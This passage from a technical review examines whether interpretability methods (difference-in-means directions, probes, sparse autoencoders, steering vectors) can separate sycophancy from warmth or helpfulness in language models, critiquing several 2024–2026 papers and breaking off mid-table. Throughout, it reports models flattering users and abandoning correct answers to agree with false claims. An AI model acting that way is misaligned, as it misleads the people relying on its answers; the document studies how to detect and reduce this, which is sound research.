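Another approach is to vary the data instead of the words. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, consider a large pool of examples and several smaller datasets drawn from it. Each smaller dataset favours examples near a chosen level of one or more concepts. The researchers prove that these datasets determine how much of each concept every example contains, under the following conditions:

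- Each example corresponds to exactly one hidden representation, and examples change smoothly as the representation changes.
- No concept's direction is a combination of the other concepts' directions.
- The selection is imprecise in a specific way, with errors that follow a bell curve of the same width for every concept.
- For n concepts there are at least n + 1 selected datasets besides the pool, with enough variety in the concepts and levels they select.
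- For any two concepts, at least one dataset selects on the first but not the second, and another selects on the second but not the first.

The theorem shows that a researcher can recover the concepts, up to their order, scale and zero point, without knowing which dataset selects on which concept.

With two concepts, such as flattery and warmth, the pool and three selected datasets would be enough. The first dataset could contain very flattering replies, the second very warm replies, and the third replies that are moderately flattering and moderately warm. The two traits can be correlated in the pool, as long as neither exactly determines the other.

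The demanding assumption is that each trait is a separate criterion, even in a dataset selected on several traits. If raters pick out "helpful" replies partly because those replies agree with the user, the theorem recovers that mixture of helpfulness and agreement, even if the raters meant to select for helpfulness alone.

Rajendran and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated data with two to four concepts. Average correlations between the recovered and true scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98. Their experiment on a language model covered only truthfulness, so it didn't test whether the method can separate two concepts.

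### Using pairs that differ in several ways

In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) train a network on pairs of texts. The network represents the difference between the two texts' activations with as few concept changes as possible. The pairs don't need labels, and the texts in a pair may differ in several unknown ways at once.

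The first of the proof's two stages assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts, that no changing concept's direction is a combination of the others, and that the changes vary enough across pairs to cover every dimension of concept space. These assumptions are not enough to separate the concepts, because the learned directions can still be any invertible mixture of the true ones. Each learned steering vector might therefore change every concept.

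The second stage uses sparsity to remove the mixing. If two replies differ only in flattery, the true description of their difference contains one change, while a mixed description will usually contain two. Averaged over many pairs, the true description therefore uses the fewest changes. This requires two more conditions:

- The sizes of the changes vary continuously, so that changes don't regularly cancel in a mixed description.
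- For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them include changes in all the other concepts.

With only flattery and warmth, the second condition requires some pairs to differ in flattery alone and some in warmth alone. It is easier to meet with three concepts, because no pair has to isolate a single one. If the third is length, it's enough for some pairs to differ in flattery and warmth, some in flattery and length, and some in warmth and length.

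The method fails when two concepts always change together. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If every pair that differs in one also differs in the other, what the network learns won't correspond to either one separately. A researcher who made pairs by rewriting curt corrections as warm agreement would have the same problem with warmth and agreement.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues scored how closely the learned dimensions matched the true concepts, with 1 being a perfect match. On a dataset with two correlated concepts, their method scored 0.90 with Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for ordinary sparse autoencoders and 0.77 for a linear probe trained on labels. On a sycophancy dataset, it scored 0.71, ahead of the best sparse autoencoder at 0.63 but well behind the probe at 1.00.

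The sycophancy score measures only how closely a dimension follows the label, and a dimension for warmth might also follow it closely. Another of their results is a reason not to judge separation by steering alone. When they gave the network more dimensions than there were changing concepts, steering became more accurate, but the match with the true concepts became much worse.

### Assumptions for sycophancy and helpfulness

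The theorems apply to concepts in general. To separate sycophancy from a stand-in for helpfulness, such as warmth or correct agreement, a researcher must assume roughly the following.

1. The definitions allow each trait to vary while the other stays fixed. They don't if "helpful" means "correct", because a reply that repeats a false claim then can't be helpful. No experiment can test this, but one can try to write a reply for each combination.

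2. The data overlap, meaning that they contain every combination of the traits. For warmth and sycophantic agreement, they need warm corrections and curt agreement with false claims. Anyone with reliable labels can check this by counting, preferably within each topic, since all the warm corrections might come from medical questions.

3. No unlabelled factor rises and falls with the labels. Users' false claims might concern harder questions than their true ones, for instance, and a "sycophancy" direction might then partly represent the model's uncertainty. Asking each question once with a true claim and once with a false one removes this difference. But the model still decides whether to agree, so its agreeing and disagreeing replies may differ in other ways. Researchers can test the factors they suspect, but no test rules out all the rest.

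4. The formula matches how the model combines the traits. Differences in means and linear probes usually rely on the traits' contributions adding up. If the data contain all four combinations of two traits, one can test this by computing
   (mean with both) − (mean with only the first) − (mean with only the second) + (mean with neither)
   which should be close to zero.

5. Interventions move only their target. Steering against sycophancy shouldn't also reduce warmth or push activations to values that never occur in normal use. Mediation analysis needs the same assumption when it sets deference to a chosen value. Researchers can check other traits with probes, but only if those probes are themselves uncontaminated. They also have to run the intervention, because, as Guo and colleagues proved, recorded activations and outputs don't generally determine its effect.

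6. Each trait has its own outcome measure. If an AI judge tends to call warm replies sycophantic, making the model colder will appear to reduce sycophancy. One can test the judge on warm corrections and curt agreement with false claims. In the arithmetic grid, one can avoid the judge altogether by checking whether the model repeated the user's number.

7. The result is stable across prompts. A direction found with arithmetic questions may do something else when a user asks for medical advice, and Buchan's vector caused far more damage under a neutral prompt than under a casual one. Testing new kinds of prompts can reveal instability, but success covers only the kinds tested.

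Researchers can design an experiment to satisfy the overlap assumption, but they will always have to justify the assumption about unlabelled factors partly by argument, even with a very large dataset.

### Steering vectors with parts that do nothing

A different result says that steering vectors aren't identified even when a researcher can intervene freely at one layer. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) base their proof on the model's response to small changes. Adding αv to the activations changes the model's output scores by approximately

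αJv

where J is the matrix of rates at which each score changes with each number in the activation. Suppose there is a vector v₀ for which Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so steering with v + v₀ has the same effect as steering with v. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space. If the null space contains anything besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect, and no test of the outputs can say which one the model "really" uses.

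This ambiguity is different from mixing two traits. Adding v₀ to a flattery vector doesn't change the replies, so it's harmless to someone who only wants to reduce flattery. Adding 0.6 units of the warmth direction makes the replies warmer, which is harmful, but a test of warmth can detect it. Measuring more outcomes can therefore reveal a mixture, but it can never locate a component that has no effect on the replies.

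Inert parts make cosines harder to interpret, because two vectors with identical effects can be almost at right angles if each contains a large, different inert part. This is one possible reason Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors reduced sycophancy despite being nearly at right angles to the sycophancy vector.

The proof is sound within its approximation, but it requires J to have a null space that is shared across prompts. Models have more possible output tokens than activation dimensions, so in principle J might have no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that in practice most dimensions barely matter. They found that activations from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

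That measures where activations usually lie, not how later layers would respond if someone moved the activations elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't verify that the two match. The small number of prompts also limits the measurement, because 200 prompts with one activation each can show variation along at most 199 dimensions in any model.

### Did the steering experiment test much?

Venkatesh and Kurapath also ran experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed each steering vector v as a difference in means, added a random unit vector orthogonal to it, and compared the replies on 100 test prompts. Classifiers scored each reply for the trait.

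The average difference between the two sets of replies was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Differences below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible. With 100 independent replies in each group, chance alone would produce an average absolute difference of about 0.11. So the classifiers found essentially no difference between the original and altered vectors.

But that is informative only if the original vector had an effect. If v hardly changed the replies, adding something else to v could easily produce replies that look the same. The paper reports that steering reliably shifted behaviour and plots the classifier scores at several strengths, but doesn't give the difference between steered and unsteered replies in standard deviations. Without that figure, we can't tell whether 0.119 is a small fraction of the steering effect or about as large as the effect.

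The size of the addition also matters. It had length one, but the paper doesn't report the length of v. If v had length 10, the addition would have turned it by only about 6 degrees, and we would expect similar behaviour.

A further test avoided this problem by making the addition the same length as v and comparing the model's raw output scores. For formality in Qwen, steering with v moved the scores by a distance of 43.73, and the addition then moved them a further 40.93. For truthfulness in Qwen, the addition moved them more than v had. These random vectors were therefore not in the null space, even if the classifiers did not detect their effects.

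Venkatesh and Kurapath instead emphasise the ratio between two distances. The distance between the scores under v and under v plus the addition was 0.47 to 0.73 times the distance between the scores under v and under an unrelated random vector of the same length. But geometry alone would put this ratio below 1, because two unrelated vectors of the same length are about √2 times that length apart. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Qwen's ratios were 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's were lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which suggests that its outputs were less sensitive to the random additions than to v.

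Two other results fit the explanation that some of the steering was weak. For sentiment in Llama, two methods of finding the vector gave directions with a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting replies differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If the first vector strongly increased positive sentiment, a vector pointing largely the other way should have a different effect. In a test across several kinds of prompts, the original and altered vectors differed by about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, the two traits closest to sycophancy. The paper attributes this to noisy classifiers, but the difference is hard to reconcile with the claim that the vectors are equivalent.

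The experiments therefore add little to the proof. They compared different vectors for the same trait and did not test whether two traits could be separated, so they do not show that sycophancy and helpfulness are inseparable.

### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Position* that papers on the inner workings of models should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They propose that each paper say whether its claim is causal, explain what identifies the effect, list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what would count against it, and discuss how its conclusions would change if an assumption failed. Their main complaint is that researchers often present a successful test, such as a change in behaviour after an ablation, as proof that their explanation is the only possible one.

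In an audit of 30 papers, two coders found none with a section devoted to identification assumptions. This finding is limited because the coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. They also agreed poorly on how much the papers disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

In a smaller audit of the main text of ten papers, Lin and Liu again found no dedicated section, though six of the papers discussed some assumptions. They chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them, so the result can't be used to estimate how common the problem is in the field. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the logic of causal claims.

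Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. Steering is one of their examples. If adding a vector makes a model more polite, the vector gives some control over politeness, but the model may not have an internal variable for politeness, and the vector may also affect other things.

They also argue that different tasks need different degrees of identification. Steering may need only the right group of related dimensions, whereas editing a specific piece of knowledge needs the individual dimensions. By the same reasoning, a direction that mixes sycophancy and warmth is enough to adjust a model's general agreeableness, but not to remove only the sycophancy.

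The assumptions matter even when a method works in practice, because success on one set of prompts often fails to carry over to others. Steering vectors have become unreliable on new kinds of prompts, and edits to a model's knowledge have stopped working when someone rephrased the question. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues raise this objection to a proposal from Nanda and colleagues to judge methods by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, though they accept that such results may be enough for exploration. A researcher who knows the assumptions knows which failure to look for before deploying the model.

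The practical view holds when a developer wants less sycophancy on a known range of prompts. The developer can measure sycophantic and genuine agreement on those prompts and choose the intervention that does best, without knowing what any direction represents. Such tests are still needed alongside the theorems, whose guarantees fail if an assumption is false. But the tests must measure both traits, since Buchan's vector looked successful by the measure it was built for.

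## Experiments that split sycophancy into parts

Researchers have tried to divide sycophancy by whether the user is right, whether the user makes a factual claim or gives an opinion, the apparent motive for agreeing, and how much the reply flatters the user. In every case they found differences inside the model, but these may reflect other ways in which the compared examples differed.

### Agreement and praise

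Vennemeyer and colleagues have the cleanest design, because they varied the truth of the user's claim, the model's agreement and its praise independently. They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple claims, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They kept only items the model reliably answered correctly when asked neutrally. The model almost never agreed with false claims on these items, so the researchers constructed the replies themselves.

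To make sure the praise was excessive, the researchers introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, so that solving 18 − 12 couldn't justify calling the user brilliant. Other replies contained similar phrases without flattery, such as "That's a passable question", so that a direction for praise couldn't reflect sentence structure alone.

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each of sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, using activations from the end of the reply. They tested each direction by its AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen example with the trait scores higher along the direction than one without it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

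In Qwen3-30B, the model studied most closely, praise was easy to detect by layer 8. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both agreement directions in every layer, with cosines below 0.2, so the model seems to represent praise separately from agreement. But every praising reply in the data was excessive, so the direction may represent praise in general rather than excessive praise specifically. Steering against it to reduce flattery might also remove deserved encouragement.

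The two agreement directions separated gradually across the layers. Their cosine similarity fell from about 0.99 in the first ten layers to 0.6 at layer 20 and 0.07 at layer 25, then rose somewhat after layer 35. The AUROC for telling the two kinds of agreement apart was 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 and above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

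### Does the direction track falsehood?

A cosine near zero could mean that the model has unrelated representations for the two kinds of agreement, or, more simply, that it registers when a statement is false. Only agreement with a false claim produces a false statement, so this alone would be enough to tell the two kinds apart.

To see how much this could explain, we can describe the four average activations in the agreement grid by three differences:

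- A is the change when the model agrees instead of disagreeing.
- F is the change when the reply is false instead of true.
- U is the change when the user's claim is false instead of true.

Four averages can differ in at most three independent ways, so these three are always enough. Suppose that the examples without a trait are an equal mix of the other three cells. The differences in means are then

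sycophantic agreement: ⅔ (A + F + U)

genuine agreement: ⅔ (A − F − U)

The two directions share A and have opposite amounts of F + U. If A is at right angles to F + U, the cosine between them is

(‖A‖² − ‖F + U‖²) / (‖A‖² + ‖F + U‖²)

The cosine is close to 1 when the agreement part dominates, and it is 0 when both parts have the same length. Cosines of 0.99, 0.6 and 0.07 would mean that the falsehood part grows from 7% of the length of the agreement part to 50% and then 93%. These figures are rough, because the reported cosines compare the main directions across nine datasets. Still, one direction for agreement and a growing signal for false statements would together produce the observed pattern, without any further representation of sycophancy.

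The signal's position in the reply makes this more plausible. In Llama-3.3-70B, directions from the last token of the reply had an AUROC of 0.97 on arithmetic and 1.00 on general factual claims, while directions from two tokens earlier had only 0.68 and 0.56. The signal may therefore mark a finished answer as false.

Incorrect disagreement, where the user is right and the model is wrong, provides false replies without agreement. Without these replies, F would have twice the weight of A in the direction for sycophantic agreement. The data do appear to include them. Vennemeyer and colleagues give an example, and their results for Llama-3.3-70B cover 10,000 sycophantic agreements, 10,000 genuine agreements and 20,000 disagreements, as a balanced grid would.

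In that model's late layers, their classifier mistook none of the disagreements for agreement. If half of those disagreements were false, the classifier can't have relied only on whether a reply was false. It could still have relied on whether a reply was both false and in agreement, and the results don't separate correct from incorrect disagreement.

A full grid allows a better test. One could estimate F by comparing false replies with true ones, weighting agreement and disagreement equally, then remove F from the direction for sycophantic agreement and check whether steering still works.

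Some datasets can't support this test. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) pairs each true claim with a false one and gives both the same reply, such as "Yes, that's right." It includes only facts that a model classifies correctly, which rules out simple ignorance. But because the assistant agrees in every example, a reply is labeled sycophantic exactly when the claim is false, so a probe can succeed by detecting false claims.

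Other evidence suggests that resisting pressure takes more than truthfulness. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compares a sycophancy direction in the attention heads of Gemma-3 with a direction for truthful answers. Steering towards truthfulness made the model more accurate but did little to stop it from abandoning correct answers when users challenged them. Steering with the sycophancy direction made this much less common and hardly affected accuracy. The two directions overlapped only slightly, with an average cosine of −0.22 across heads. However, this sycophancy direction came from conversations in which users challenged an answer, so the result doesn't show how much falsehood the direction from the agreement grid contains.

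### Steering each kind of agreement

To measure how cleanly steering separates the traits, Vennemeyer and colleagues define selectivity at each layer as

selectivity = |change in the target trait| / max(1, |largest change in another trait|)

with changes in percentage points. The minimum of 1 in the denominator stops a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. Since a ratio can also hide how small an effect is, they report the changes themselves, averaged over layers. In the table, the first number is the change in the target trait and the second is the largest change in another trait.

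| Model | Steering sycophantic agreement | Steering genuine agreement | Steering praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 / 1.02 | 8.67 / 0.40 | 9.34 / 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 / 1.51 | 4.13 / 0.24 | 3.86 / 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 / 0.55 | 7.55 / 2.20 | 38.75 / 7.89 |

Steering always changed the target behavior most, although steering praise in Llama had a sizeable side effect. Selective steering worked only in some layers. Steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed the target by at least 3 points, with a selectivity of at least 3, in 54% of layers. Steering praise in Qwen3-4B met both thresholds in only 11%.

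The researchers measured praise by having the model complete the phrase "you are" and classifying the adjective it produced. This shows that steering affects how the model describes a user when it has to, but it doesn't show whether the model would flatter someone in an ordinary reply.

The starting rates create a more serious problem for the agreement results. Half of the users' claims were true, and the unsteered model agreed with all of the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so genuine agreement was already at its maximum and sycophantic agreement was near zero. When the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up, genuine agreement could not rise with it, and when they steered genuine agreement down, sycophantic agreement could barely fall.

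Suppose both directions controlled the same general tendency to agree. Increasing that tendency would make the model agree with more false claims, but couldn't raise its agreement with true ones. Decreasing it would make the model agree with fewer true claims, but sycophantic agreement couldn't fall below zero. Each intervention would look selective, as in the table, even though both acted on the same tendency.

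A harder test avoids these limits. On questions adapted from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's unsteered replies agreed with a user's false claim and 6.2% agreed with a true one. The researchers used a steering strength of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiments.

| Steering | Change in sycophantic agreement (points) | Change in genuine agreement (points) |
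|---|---|---|
| Towards sycophantic agreement | +2.9 | +0.1 |
| Away from sycophantic agreement | −4.5 | −0.2 |
| Towards genuine agreement | +0.9 | +2.9 |
| Away from genuine agreement | −0.2 | −0.9 |

If a single mechanism controlled both sycophantic and genuine agreement, steering with either vector would change the two rates in the same proportion. Instead, each vector mainly raised the kind of agreement it was meant to raise. This is better evidence that the two can be controlled separately than the larger effects on arithmetic and simple facts.

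But the effects are small. A change of 2.9 points is about 71 of the 2,451 replies, and even the largest reduction left most of the sycophantic agreement in place. The paper reports selectivities of 4.5 and 2.9, but every side effect was below one point, so those ratios are just the largest change in each target. The researchers also didn't check what the model knew, so it may have agreed with some false claims because it didn't know they were false.

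Results were mixed on SYCON-Bench, where users press a false belief over several turns. Steering with the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But both vectors increased the number of times the model switched sides by similar amounts, 0.14 for sycophantic agreement and 0.10 for genuine agreement.

As a further check, the researchers removed whole subspaces. For each trait they combined the directions from all nine datasets into a matrix U with perpendicular columns of length one, then replaced each activation h with

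h − UUᵀh

Removing a trait's own subspace reduced its detection to about chance, with an AUROC of 0.44 to 0.55 for sycophantic agreement. In later layers, removing the subspace of one kind of agreement left the other detectable. This largely follows from the cosines, because removing one of two perpendicular directions leaves the other intact. The same result would occur even if both directions were mixtures of A and F + U.

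Steering remained selective after the researchers removed the other two traits' subspaces from each direction. The remaining part of each direction therefore still affects behaviour, though the experiment doesn't show what that part represents.

A developer might only need to combine agreement with a signal for falsehood. Steering against that combination could reduce agreement with false claims while sparing agreement with true ones. Buchan's vector lacked this advantage because it came from contrasting disagreement with agreement of every kind, so it targets what agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims have in common.

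### Facts and opinions

Buchan also measured how far the regions for sycophantic and factual agreement overlap. On a scale where 1 means identical, the overlap was 0.15, compared with 0.32 for random divisions of the same activations. But the sycophantic examples were mostly matters of taste, such as agreeing both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, while the factual ones were about things like the shape of the Earth. The regions may therefore differ because of the subject rather than the kind of agreement.

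Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the difference between factual and opinion sycophancy. In their definition of factual sycophancy, a model first corrects a false claim, then accepts it after the user objects. In opinion sycophancy, the model first disagrees or stays neutral, then adopts the user's opinion.

The test for a double dissociation comes from neuropsychology. If a brain injury leaves someone able to do one task but not another, the two tasks may use different processes, or the second may simply be harder. If another patient has the opposite pattern, the two cases form a double dissociation, which difficulty can't easily explain. In a language model, this would mean that factual sycophancy can be changed without affecting opinion sycophancy, and that opinion sycophancy can be changed without affecting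 factual sycophancy.

For each type, the researchers generated 3,000 conversations with an initial claim, a reply and an objection such as "No, that's not true." Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B each wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled it. The researchers selected 500 sycophantic and 500 non-sycophantic examples per type for each model. They tested each type's probe and steering vector on both types.

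| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two steering vectors | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| AUROC of the factual probe on factual / opinion cases | 0.98 / 0.91 | 0.91 / 0.61 |
| AUROC of the opinion probe on opinion / factual cases | 0.93 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.70 |
| Change in factual sycophancy with the factual / opinion vector (points) | 68 / 64 | 22 / 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy with the opinion / factual vector (points) | 80 / 82 | 59 / 19 |

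In Gemma, each vector works about equally well on both types, so there is no dissociation. In Llama, the dissociation is partial, even though the vectors are almost at right angles. Each vector works best on its own type, but the opinion vector still has half the factual vector's effect on factual sycophancy, and the factual vector has about a third of the opinion vector's effect on opinion sycophancy. The same recipe may therefore produce a steering vector that covers both types in one model and mostly one type in another.

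The wording of the replies may account for some of this. Baez and colleagues trained a classifier on the words alone, and it nearly matched the probes. In Gemma, its AUROC was 0.97 on factual cases and 0.91 on opinion cases, 0.01 to 0.02 below the probes. In Llama, the scores were 0.88 and 0.84.

In their examples, Gemma's sycophantic replies of both types begin by telling the user they are right to object, and its non-sycophantic replies begin "Okay, I understand you disagree." A direction that tracks those opening words would transfer easily between facts and opinions. One could test this explanation by training the word classifier on one type and applying it to the other. If it transferred as well as the probes, the high cosine would be weak evidence of a deeper shared mechanism.

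The researchers also tried using the distinction to reduce sycophancy in Llama. A single vector built from both types lowered factual sycophancy to 11% at best and opinion sycophancy to 14%. Two vectors with separately chosen strengths lowered them to 9% and 7% at best. The researchers counted only settings at which few replies became too unclear to classify.

We should expect some gain, because two adjustable strengths give more settings to choose from than one. The lowest rates for the two types may also come from different settings, while a deployed model would need one setting for both. The users in the factual conversations were always wrong, so a model that never conceded would do well on this test. We therefore can't tell whether the steered model would still concede when a user corrected a real mistake.

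Perfect separation by a probe can be weak evidence that a model represents two types of sycophancy differently. Even in Gemma, where the two types share a direction, a probe distinguished factual from opinion sycophancy with an AUROC of 1.00. But it distinguished factual from opinion conversations almost as well (0.99) when neither reply was sycophantic, so it was probably detecting the subject of the conversation.

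### Three motives for agreeing

In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah, who had earlier proposed building sycophancy from personality traits, divide it into three modes by motive. Someone in the warm mode agrees in order to preserve harmony, in the ingratiating mode to gain approval or advantage, and in the conflict-avoidant mode to escape a hostile reaction.

They gave Gemma-2-9B 948 situations involving social pressure, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. For each situation, a system prompt described one of the three characters or a neutral one for the model to play. The researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the one for the neutral character in the same situation.

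A clustering algorithm sorted these differences perfectly by character without labels, and linear probes reached 100% accuracy from layer 14 onwards, but GPT-4o-mini identified the character behind a reply only 57.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that the modes are distinct inside the model even though they produce similar behaviour.

The two accuracies aren't comparable. The probes learned from labelled examples and read the prompt before the model had replied. GPT-4o-mini had no such training and read only the replies. It chose among five characters, including one instructed to resist sycophancy, so chance was 20%. It recognised 72% of the ingratiating replies but only 18.7% of the conflict-avoidant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had almost the same overall accuracy, 57.5%, but recognised 39.3% of the conflict-avoidant replies, so some of the confusion came from the judge. A classifier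 trained on the replies would be a fairer comparison.

The system prompts could also explain the perfect separation, because every example of a mode used the same character description. Subtracting the neutral activation removes the effect of the situation but leaves the effect of replacing one description with another. Any remaining trace of the description is then enough to identify the mode. Activations from four prompts asking for different dialects might separate just as well.

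The prompts may also explain the modes' similarity. Their average shifts had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87, which the paper attributes to a shared sycophancy direction. But all three descriptions say the character changes position to suit other people, so a shared direction could reflect that instruction.

To test whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers took the part of each mode's average shift that lay along its eight main directions at layer 18 and added it to the model while it played the neutral character. This recovered 0.98 of the full behavioural change for the ingratiating mode, 0.86 for the warm mode and 0.40 for the conflict-avoidant mode. The ingratiating result was fairly consistent across situations, with a standard deviation of 0.34, but the other two varied widely, with standard deviations of about 2.3.

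Removing the directions from a model that was playing a sycophantic character had little effect. The researchers measured this by

necessity = (KL_directions − KL_random) / (KL_layer − KL_random)

Each KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after an intervention. It is larger when the probabilities change more. The first intervention removes the mode's directions, the second removes the same number of random directions, and the third removes the layer's whole output. Necessity never exceeded 0.07, even with 32 directions.

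The paper attributes this to redundancy, with other parts of the model carrying the same information. One source is the prompt. The researchers removed the directions only at the last token and in one layer, so later layers could still get that information from the prompt's description of the character. The low score is also relative to destroying a layer's whole output, which is an extreme comparison, so it doesn't tell us how much less sycophantic the replies became.

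The researchers tested the role of the prompts with 80 new situations that didn't describe a character but used a different kind of pressure for each mode. In the warm situations, someone vulnerable wanted reassurance. The ingratiating ones offered recognition or promotion, and the conflict-avoidant ones involved someone angry or threatening. New probes distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18 and 100% from layer 22 onward.

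This shows that the character descriptions aren't the only source of separation, but it replaces them with another obvious cue. A probe could tell a distressed friend from a furious boss without detecting any motive for agreeing. The test also used activations from the prompt, so the model didn't have to agree with anyone.

A stricter test applied the original probes, trained with character descriptions, to the new situations. At layer 18 their accuracy was 35%, about chance level for three modes. After the researchers standardised the two sets of activations separately, accuracy rose to 58.3% at layer 18 and 81.7% at layer 22. Each mode therefore has something in common across the two settings, but it may again be the subject matter. For example, the ingratiating character seeks "recognition, approval, belonging, or opportunity", and the ingratiating situations offered recognition, promotion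 or belonging.

A better control would keep the theme and change the behaviour. Two characters could be equally anxious about conflict, with one giving in and the other always voicing disagreement. If the conflict-avoidant direction separated the two characters, it would be related to agreeing. If it responded equally to both, it would represent anxiety or conflict.

The same concern applies to the paper's claim that the model is conflict-avoidant by default. Activations for the neutral character were closest to the conflict-avoidant mode in 84.7% of situations. But the closest of three modes may not be very close, and the neutral character's "thoughtful and balanced" description may just resemble a cautious character more than an enthusiastic one.

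### Degrees of flattery

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) tried to remove irrelevant differences by refining the examples step by step. They started with a supposedly neutral reply from Llama 3.1 8B and had the model make it more sycophantic in three successive rewrites. Three rewrites in the other direction produced increasingly dismissive replies, giving seven levels in total.

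They then kept only the layer 19 sparse autoencoder features whose average activity never fell from one level to the next, going from neutral towards either extreme. The idea is that an incidental feature might differ between two replies by chance but is unlikely to keep increasing with sycophancy.

This removes some noise, since four averages in random order would be increasing about one time in 24. But a trait that rises along with sycophancy passes the same test. The test also may not be very selective, since about a third of the model's ordinary activation dimensions changed steadily across the levels in every layer the researchers checked.

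An AI judge's ratings of the replies show which traits the rewriting changed. The scale runs from 0 to 4.

| Trait | Three steps towards dismissive | Neutral | One step towards sycophantic | Three steps towards sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overt flattery | 0.00 | 1.20 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.04 | 2.00 | 3.96 | 4.00 |
| Conforming to the user's beliefs | 0.32 | 1.56 | 1.68 | 0.96 |
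| Failing to correct the user | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Flattery and positive sentiment reached the top of the scale after the first rewrite, while conforming to the user's beliefs eventually fell below its neutral level. The selected features' total activity followed the same pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.75 with overt flattery, 0.71 with over-eagerness and 0.69 with positive sentiment, but only 0.03 with conforming to the user's beliefs. The correlation with failing to correct the user was also 0.03, but that result is less informative because few replies showed this failure.

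Bohacek and colleagues present this as evidence that the features track sycophancy and not surface confounds. But they count positive sentiment and politeness among the attributes of sycophancy, and one would want to rule out those traits to separate sycophancy from warmth.

Classifiers using these features identified dismissive, neutral and sycophantic replies with up to 98.3% accuracy, compared with 54 to 64% for Gemini models acting as judges. A classification counted as correct if it matched the level the researchers had asked for, but the "neutral" replies already averaged 6 on a judge's scale from −10 to +10, so a judge could be marked wrong for accurately calling one sycophantic. Using ordinary pairs of neutral and sycophantic replies also gave 98.3% accuracy on the original kind of prompt. On three new kinds, the graded method reached 98.3 to 100%, compared with 88.3 to 96.7% for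 the ordinary pairs.

To test steering, the researchers switched the features off and scored 50 replies on three dimensions of ELEPHANT, the benchmark of social sycophancy, where lower scores are better. The ten versions they tried averaged 0.40, and the best scored 0.33, the same as a system prompt asking the model not to be sycophantic. Anthropic's persona vectors scored 0.43, but the best version's advantage over them may partly reflect the choice of settings.

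None of the three dimensions measures whether the model endorses false claims or still agrees with true ones. Given what the features track, switching them off should reduce gushing praise, but there is little reason to expect the model to correct more false claims.

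## Methods that remove what two traits share

When the directions for two traits overlap, the obvious response is to take the overlap out. Researchers have four main ways of doing this.

| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | Finished directions for the traits | Subtract from one direction the part that lies along another | Directions at right angles |
| Orthogonality penalty | Activations with labels for every trait | Fit all the directions together, at a cost for every angle that isn't a right angle | Directions at or near right angles |
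| Concept erasure | Activations with labels for one trait | Change the activations as little as possible until no linear probe can read the trait | Edited activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | Learn a list of directions that can rebuild each activation from a few entries | A dictionary in which to look for the traits |

Removing the overlap corrects an error if the overlap comes only from the data, but introduces an error if the model really does represent flattery partly as warmth. None of the four methods can distinguish these cases.

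### Projection

In the example with 100 replies, the uneven data turned the true directions for flattery and warmth, (1, 0) and (0, 1), into the estimates w_A = (1, 0.6) and w_B = (0.6, 1). Projection subtracts from the flattery estimate the part that lies along the warmth estimate:

w_A − (w_A·w_B / ‖w_B‖²) w_B = (1, 0.6) − 0.88 × (0.6, 1) ≈ (0.47, −0.28)

The result points along (1, −0.6). It contains as much warmth relative to flattery as before, but with the opposite sign, so steering towards flattery now makes the replies colder. The new vector is at right angles to the estimated warmth direction, as intended. But that estimate contains some flattery, so a vector at right angles to it must point partly away from true warmth. The same thing may have happened when researchers subtracted positive emotion from the compliance direction and found that the remainder reduced sycophancy.

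With several traits, people usually project their directions in sequence (the Gram–Schmidt procedure). This leaves the first direction unchanged and removes from each later one whatever it shares with those before it. The order therefore determines which trait keeps the shared part.

| Order | Flattery points along | Warmth points along |
|---|---|---|
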